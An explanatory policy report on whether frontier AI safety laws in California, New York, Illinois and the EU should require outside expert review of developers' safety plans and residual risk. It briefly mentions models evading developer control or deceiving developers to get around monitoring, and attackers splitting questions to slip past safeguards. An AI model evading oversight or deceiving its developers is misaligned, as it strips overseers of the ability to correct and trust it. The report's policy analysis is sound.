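# Should Frontier AI Safety Laws Require Expert Review of Safety Plans and Remaining Risk?

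## Safety plans, residual risk and the kinds of outside check

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI safety law, a statute regulating the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model when they release it. None requires an independent expert to judge whether the plan works, or whether the risk that remains after the developer carries it out is acceptable. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the laws should require that, and part of the disagreement is about what exactly an outsider would check.

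### Which models and which risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only large frontier developers to write a safety plan. A *large frontier developer* is a company that trains a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

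*Catastrophic risk* has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
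- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and California define catastrophic risk the same way and have the same requirements for safety plans, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The definition excludes harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, as well as lawful activities of the federal government. It would also exclude a wave of small frauds that added up to billions of dollars, because no single incident would reach the threshold.

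### What a safety plan contains

Companies wrote safety plans before any law required them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Legislators then built on these documents. The Illinois Act calls a *safety plan* a "frontier AI framework", which consists of "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

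The Act lists ten subjects for the plan, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The list sets neither the danger thresholds nor the required strength of safeguards, so the developer decides both. In *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers stated that they intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

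A typical plan has five core parts. METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea of such plans, compares the plans of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Capability thresholds describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. METR found them in nine of the twelve plans. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's safety plan under California law, has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the middle tier if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the top tier if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

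The plan also sets out tests of whether a model has reached a threshold and the safeguards that apply once it has. All twelve plans include safeguards on the use of a released model. Eleven also cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Weights need their own protection because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

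Finally, nine of the plans set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. These decision rules can change quickly. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. A rewrite that took effect in February 2026, after METR's survey, replaced that commitment with plans for the company itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

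Anthropic also keeps two documents. It publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An auditor who checked the company against the statutory plan would not necessarily check it against the voluntary one.

### From a dangerous capability to a claim about residual risk

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff first test the model on proxy tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. The results can understate what the model can do because users later find better prompts and attach better tools, so OpenAI treats a one-time round of testing as a lower bound on capability.

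The developer then compares the results with its threshold, which takes judgement. In OpenAI's plan, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. Staff also consider tests by outside organisations and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. When staff have been unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, they have treated it as having done so.

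OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026 with its model Astra. Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but it paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It later rated Astra Critical, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported results that it said supported that rating.

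Once a model is over the threshold, or might be, the developer applies safeguards. Against biological misuse, these include classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), limits on who can use the model without the classifiers, and monitoring for users who break the rules. The developer then tests its safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic runs bug bounties that reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get forbidden answers past the safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the goal of having an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all those outsiders combined.

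The developer then judges the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Under a process that OpenAI described in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends to the company's leadership whether to deploy. OpenAI's plan rules out deployment while residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Both companies take outside advice but decide for themselves.

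### An invented example

The numbers here are made up to show how the parts fit together. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model to build a weapon, and 1% of those it helps succeed. Without safeguards, the model helps all 200, and 2 succeed each year.

Suppose 200 people a year try to get past a developer's safeguards, and 1% of those who get through carry out a successful attack. The developer tests its safeguards and reports that they stop 98% of the people who try. Four people would then get through, so the developer's claimed residual risk is 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years on average. If the safeguards really stop only 90%, 20 people get through and the expected number is 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

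| Share of people the safeguards stop | People the model helps each year | Expected successes each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 2 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 98% | 4 | 0.04 |

The calculation is attempts × (1 − share stopped) × success rate. An error of eight percentage points in the share stopped makes the risk five times as large, because the share that gets through rises from 2% to 10%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from about 4% to about 18%.

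Real plans are not this tidy. Nobody knows how many people will try, and OpenAI says it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. But a developer that says residual risk is low is relying on some estimate of each of these quantities, even if it never writes the numbers down.

### Four things an outsider could check

Any of the numbers in the example could be wrong, and so could the rule for acting on them. In the post *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab, a research associate in AI governance, argues for adding mandatory outside assessment to New York's RAISE Act and separates four kinds of check.

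The simplest outside check is a *compliance audit*, which establishes whether the developer did what its plan says. Suppose the plan in the example says that staff will try 1,000 misuse requests on the finished model, that a committee will review the result, and that the company will release the model only if the safeguards block at least 95%. An auditor asks for the records and finds 1,000 requests, 980 of them blocked, along with the committee's minutes and a signature. The developer followed its plan, so it rightly passes.

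But the company's own staff wrote those 1,000 requests, in plain wording. Real attackers rephrase, split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces and share the tricks that work, and the safeguards stop only 90% of their attempts. Everything in the audit is correct, yet the residual risk is five times the published figure. The true rate is also below the company's own 95% bar, so if its staff had measured it properly, the company would have had to stop the release under its plan.

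Testing the safeguards under attack would uncover the 90%. In such a test, an assessor acts as a determined misuser and tries to get dangerous help from the model. Schwab argues that safeguards need to hold under this kind of pressure as well as in benign test conditions.

An assessor can also replicate the capability tests to check whether the developer's results are accurate, cherry-picked or gamed. In the example, this would test the estimate that 1% of the people the model helps would succeed. If better prompting shows that 3% would, then even safeguards that stop 98% leave 0.12 successes a year, three times the claim. Weak testing could also cause a worse mistake by putting the model below the threshold when it belongs above it. The plan may then call for no extra safeguards, and the example goes back to at least 2 successes a year.

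The remaining check is whether the plan itself is good enough, which matters even when every measurement is right and the developer follows its own rule. If safeguards stop exactly 95%, the developer meets its rule, but ten people a year still get help, which leads to one success every ten years. Under the state laws' definition, each success could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The plan might also leave out a route to harm. The calculation above covers people who use the model through the developer's own service, but not anyone who steals the weights. Schwab considers this check arguably the most important of the four, and the hardest to carry out because no authoritative standard for a good plan exists yet.

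In practice the kinds of check overlap. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy in 2024, it listed several lapses, and it still publishes the list. One set of tests finished three days late, which is purely a compliance issue and probably didn't affect anyone's safety. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. That is a compliance issue too, but it also gives a reason to doubt the test results. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

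The company's current policy separates two of these tasks. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. By design, this review does not look at substantive outcomes. The company has also said it will work toward having outside experts publish their views of its risk reports, including the quality of the reasoning and the overall level of risk. This second kind of review is an *expert assessment*, an outside judgement of whether the safety plan works and how much residual risk there is. It can draw on replicated tests and on attacks against the safeguards.

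A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It covers a single system, unlike a safety plan, which covers a whole company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case must also justify the plan by showing why a developer that follows it will avoid unacceptable risk. The 1,000 logged requests in the example would not be a safety case on their own, because the developer would also have to argue that they resemble what attackers will try and that 0.04 successes a year is low enough. Companies have started to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes, alongside a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development.

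A frontier AI safety law could require none of these checks, in which case developers would publish their plans and reports, the state could penalise them for false statements, and outside review would stay voluntary. A law could instead require a compliance audit, as Illinois will every year from 2028. The most demanding option is an expert assessment, in which someone independent of the developer must judge whether the plan works and how much residual risk is left.

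## What the laws now require

Four laws set duties on catastrophic risk for the largest AI developers. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois gives developers another year to write a safety plan. The European Union's AI Act (2024) has imposed similar duties since August 2025.

The AI Act covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough that a failure or misuse could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act states the duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills in the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

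| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue floor |
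| Dates in force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plan and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement by the European Commission since August 2, 2026 |
| Safety plan | Developer must publish and follow one covering ten subjects | Same ten subjects, "in detail" | Same ten subjects | Code: developer sends its plan to the EU's AI Office |
| Transparency report | Public, at release, with summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form | Code: full report to the AI Office by release |
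| Outside review | Developer must disclose its use of third parties; no review required | Same | Same, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Code: independent external evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protects covered employees; anonymous internal channel | No special rules; general labour law applies | Protects covered employees; anonymous internal channel; general law protects other employees | EU whistleblower directive, which includes contractors |
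| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety plan describing how the company approaches ten subjects:

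1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the plan
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards
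6. updating the plan, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. securing the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Like the Illinois list, this one leaves the standards to the developer. *SB 53* (2025), a September 11 analysis for legislators by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

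But a large developer must implement and comply with whatever plan it writes, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. Suppose a plan, like the invented one in the previous section, allows release only if the safeguards block at least 95% of misuse requests. Releasing a model whose safeguards block 93% would break the law. If the plan had promised only "strong safeguards", the attorney general would find it much harder to prove a violation. Precise commitments therefore create more legal risk for a company than vague ones.

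A company must review its plan at least once a year and can change it without outside approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the change can take effect before the public learns of it.

Every company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their plans, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the plan. Companies can put this information in the system cards they already publish. They may redact trade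 secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

Both of SB 53's provisions on outside assessors require only disclosure. The plan must describe the developer's approach to using them, and the transparency report must summarise how far they took part. A developer could comply with both by writing that it relies on its own staff, explaining why, and reporting for each model that no outsider took part. It could also comply by hiring a firm for two days, letting it try only the finished product, and describing that arrangement. SB 53 does not define "third party", require assessors to be independent of the developer, or set a minimum level of access for them.

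An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose when and how much access they gave outside assessors before release and whether those assessors were independent, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of July 16. It also covered any limits developers placed on the assessment or on what assessors could tell the public or the government. The final law requires only the summary of how involved evaluators were, so a reader may not be able to tell a thorough outside assessment from a token one.

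SB 53 does penalise dishonesty. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their plans. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The developer in the invented example published a claim that its safeguards stop 98% of attackers, when they really stop 90%. If its staff reasonably believed their tests, the company broke no law by publishing the wrong number. If they later learned the true figure and kept repeating the old one, the company would have trouble claiming that exemption.

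Companies must also report some things to the state that they don't have to make public. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report stolen weights that the thief had not yet used. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

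Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. State law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue. Only the attorney general can seek it. Smaller companies that train frontier models must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. New York's and Illinois's penalty clauses also exclude smaller companies.

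California legislators have tried twice to require outside audits. SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them annually, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In July 2025 the Assembly committee added annual compliance audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would have time to set up. Legislators removed the audits that September to address opponents' concerns.

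### New York

Published summaries disagree about when New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, lost its audit requirement. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in March 2025. It required large developers to hire a third party for a compliance audit every year, and it protected employees who raised concerns. The second draft kept both provisions. The third, the New York State Senate's final *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped both. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, dates the third draft to June 9 and the Senate's vote to June 12. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this third draft in December 2025.

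*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists the audit and the employee protections among the provisions that a 2026 amendment removed from the law signed in December. But the signed text contains neither. New York legislators dropped the audit before they passed the bill, months before the governor negotiated changes to it.

Hochul signed the law on the condition that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It replaced nearly the whole law with wording close to California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) removes the earlier ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million,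 and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York's law still differs from California's in a few ways. It requires a safety plan to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A developer that wrote one vague sentence on third parties would have a weaker case that it had complied in New York, though it could still explain in detail that it uses no third parties. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened.

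Large frontier developers also have to register with New York State by filing a statement that names their owners and contact people. They must renew it at least every two years and share the cost of running the programme. A company that operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The biggest difference between New York's law and California's may turn out to be the regulator. New York's amended Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules, a power California's law does not give its Office of Emergency Services. The New York office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their safety plans. That clause would probably support a rule that developers disclose more about their outside assessors, but it is doubtful that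 it would support a rule that they hire any, because it covers only reporting and publication.

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA. The state has since opened a registration portal, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

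Hochul has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans, according to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This could give New York something close to an expert assessment without legally requiring developers to get one. But the Act does not let DIGIT or the centre reject a plan or demand access to a model.

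In May 2026, Gounardes proposed bringing back a yearly outside check of whether developers follow their plans. Smith Moses' bill tracker page *Require Outside AI Audits* lists the proposal as still in a Senate committee.

### Illinois

Illinois's Public Act 104-0538, which began as SB 315, takes effect on two dates. From January 1, 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Act's ban on false statements and its whistleblower rules apply. Large frontier developers will have to register with the state every year, pay a share of its costs, and send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

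From January 1, 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance.

The Act gives no separate date for transparency reports, so they appear to start in 2027. For a year, a large developer's report would have to summarise assessments made under a plan that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little, because the same companies already need a plan in California. The reports must also include their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which Illinois legislators intended to make companies' claims easier to verify.

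All three states let a developer meet some or all of their requirements by following a federal standard. In California and New York, a developer can meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that state officials have designated as equivalent or stricter. In Illinois, a developer could meet the whole Act this way, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements at least roughly as strict as the state's. Congress could still override the state laws altogether, and Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging it to do so.

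### Whistleblower protections

California and Illinois have special rules for whistleblowers, but New York does not. These rules protect *covered employees*, meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The term would include a researcher who tests whether a model can help make biological weapons, but not a salesperson, and probably not an engineer who only works on making the model faster.

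Covered employees can report a violation of the frontier AI law. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. In both cases, they must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

In California, covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. California's list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. Neither list includes journalists. Developers may not punish employees for these reports or use contracts, such as confidentiality agreements, to prevent them.

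In the invented example, a covered employee who learned that the safeguards stop only 90% of attackers would often have no violation to report, because the company followed its plan. She would have to base her report on the danger itself, with reasonable cause to believe that it was specific and substantial. That may be hard to establish when the estimated risk is one successful attack every five years.

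Large developers must also give covered employees a way to raise these concerns anonymously inside the company. The standard here is lower, since the employee needs only a good-faith belief. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and response, so it needs a way to reply to someone it cannot identify. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights, for example by displaying a workplace notice or by sending a written notice each year and having employees acknowledge it.

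California gives employees who sue over retaliation stronger protections than Illinois does. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can order the company to stop while the case continues, and can make it pay a winning employee's legal fees. The corresponding section of the Illinois Act has none of these provisions, and the Act creates no private right to sue. An employee there would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which legislators amended to mention violations of the AI law explicitly.

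The Illinois Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports that covered employees make under "Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is about something else. A court would probably correct the mistake, but until one does, employees cannot be sure that their reports will stay confidential.

Many people who might notice a problem are not covered employees, and contractors are the largest group. SB 53 covers only employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum says it protects contractors too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes that legislators made in 2025 to answer opponents. The July draft of the bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, and those firms' staff, from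 going to the authorities. New York's first draft covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

If an outside assessor signs a confidentiality agreement and then finds that a developer's safeguards are weak, SB 53 does not protect the assessor for reporting this to the attorney general. The developer can decide how much the assessor may disclose, and its transparency report does not have to mention the restriction.

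Other employees depend on general whistleblower laws. California's law protects those who report a violation of the law, so the salesperson in the example, who knows of a danger but no violation, would have little protection. Illinois's law would protect the salesperson better because it also covers employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In New York, section 740 of the Labor Law protects people who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Its definition of an employee includes many independent contractors, so a contractor in New York may have protection that a contractor in California does not. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster says, so New York workers lack the anonymous channel and the monthly updates.

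### The European Union

The AI Act reaches more companies than the state laws. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold. There is no revenue floor, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold. The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by testing it adversarially
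- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice turns these duties into a process much like the one in the companies' own plans. A company that signs the Code must write a plan, called a Safety and Security Framework, with criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The company commits not to go ahead with a model that fails those criteria. Every signatory has to consider harmful manipulation, which the state laws do not list, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

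For each model, the company also writes a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It sends both documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European regulators therefore see more of a developer's reasoning than American state officials do, though the public may see less than it does in the United States.

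The Code also goes further than any of the three state laws on outside testing before release. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases, its report to the AI Office must explain why it used no outside evaluators. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model to look for problems.

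The evaluators test a model's capabilities and attack its safeguards, but they don't review the safety plan. Each signatory still decides what the results mean and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it reviews its own plan about once a year.

The Code's incident rules are also broader than California's. A signatory has 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. It has 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

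Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that they do so by other adequate means.

A 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers, and since August 2026 it has covered violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees, and each member state puts it into effect through its own law. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and give feedback within three months. The directive covers violations of the law, so it would offer less help than California's rules to someone who saw a danger but no violation.

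The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties started have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

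The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, when it cannot tell from documents whether a developer has complied or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must then provide access to the model. No American state regulator has an equivalent power under these laws. But the Act does not require the Commission to use this power for any particular model, so a developer can still release one without an outside judgement of its residual risk.

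## The case against requiring outside review

Most opponents of mandatory outside review accept the rest of the state laws. They would have developers publish safety plans and follow them, let the attorney general punish false statements, and leave each company to decide whether to bring in outsiders. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), published in October by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends this approach. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

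Trade groups objected to the compliance audit proposed in Illinois, but several of their objections apply more strongly to an expert assessment.

### Immature tests and subjective verdicts

No agreed method exists for measuring how dangerous a frontier model is. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on outside review by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the problem. Assessors have no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so they design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a score. Some tests may also measure the wrong thing. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which a model hunts for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, may show skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks.

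The methods are also falling behind the models, as Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out.

A mandate could make a weak testing method hard to replace. Suppose a legislature adopted the 1,000 plainly worded requests from the invented example as the official test of safeguards. Developers would tune their safeguards to similar requests, and assessors would approve those safeguards. If attackers then learned to split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, the test would stay the same until someone amended the rule.

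Legislators can avoid this by requiring a review without prescribing its method. The National Law Review suggests that requiring effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. But a less prescriptive law leaves more to the reviewer's judgement, and the trade groups objected to that too.

In May 2026 the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, CNHI reported. Legislators responded with amendments on who could do the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected, telling a committee that Illinois would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" about compliance, with no national standards or certifications to guide them. The final Act requires auditors to be competent and financially independent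 of the developer, but it creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board, according to a Korea Times op-ed, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026).

Linero's complaint applies better to an expert assessment than to the audit she was opposing. Records can show whether a company ran 1,000 tests and held a committee meeting, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether the tests resemble what attackers will try, or whether one successful attack every 25 years is rare enough. If a state fined a developer based on one assessor's opinion, it would be punishing the company for breaking an unwritten standard.

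Critics have also criticized vague standards when officials do the judging. In 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop certifications for companies that sell AI to California, covering matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy". The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, objected that the order defines none of these terms and sets no threshold for compliance, which leaves officials to decide what the terms mean.

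Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, made a similar complaint about the federal government in June 2026, after it had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argued that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system, and that even the officials running it did not know what a company had to do to pass. He expected that, without a standard, they would refuse every request for a general release. Ball was not arguing against all oversight, and he thinks it was a mistake to treat state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic risk.

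The danger Ball describes is greatest when a model's release depends on an assessor's approval. A law could instead require the developer to commission an expert assessment and publish its conclusions, with no penalty for a bad one. If two assessors disagreed, the public would have more information and the developer would suffer no legal harm. The developer would also still be free to release the model.

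### What developers know, and what a pass can hide

A developer's staff know how they trained a model, what went wrong and which safeguards they added. The Frontier Model Forum therefore holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. To repeat a developer's test properly, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. Sharing them can expose trade secrets, and the developer may have no secure way to share some of its systems.

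The Forum's members do hire outsiders, at the times and to the depth they expect to be most useful. This voluntary approach has a practical advantage because few organisations can do rigorous assessments. A company that chooses for itself can have them assess a model near a danger threshold and skip one far below it, while a uniform rule might require them to assess both.

But the company also decides which models are far below the threshold, and its staff may be wrong despite their inside knowledge. According to the Forum, outsiders who repeat a developer's tests sometimes find errors in the original work or biases in the scoring that the developer had not noticed.

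Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. AI companies therefore employ most of the people who could judge their models, and they are also racing to sell those models. She argues that drug companies also know their products well but still have to run clinical trials under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. Developers' expertise is a good reason to give assessors access to the companies' staff and records, but a weaker reason to do without assessors.

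Outside review can also make people too confident. Suppose the invented example had ten developers, two with safeguards that stop 90% of attackers and eight with safeguards that stop 98%. Together they would face an expected 0.72 successful attacks a year (2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.04). If assessors catch one of the weak developers, which then fixes its safeguards, but miss the other, the expected number falls to 0.56. But all ten developers now hold a favourable review, and they might use it to justify opening their models to more people. If attempted misuse then rises by 30%, the expected number rises to 0.73, slightly higher than it was before the reviews.

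A passed review could mislead people if they read more into it than it deserves. Assessors could reduce this danger by publishing what they did not have the time or access to test. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises a legal version of the problem when it asks whether a positive result in a voluntary audit means that the government will not take the company to court. If it did, a weak review would give the developer some legal protection as well as good publicity.

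### Publish first, and gather evidence

Publishing safety plans already allows considerable scrutiny without a mandatory assessor. Researchers can compare companies' plans, as METR did with twelve, and employees can compare a plan with what they see at work. Supporters of California's law also expect it to build up information needed for future AI policy, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

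A published plan is limited evidence. Readers of the hypothetical developer's plan could not have discovered that its 98% figure was wrong, and the state could not have punished an honest mistake.

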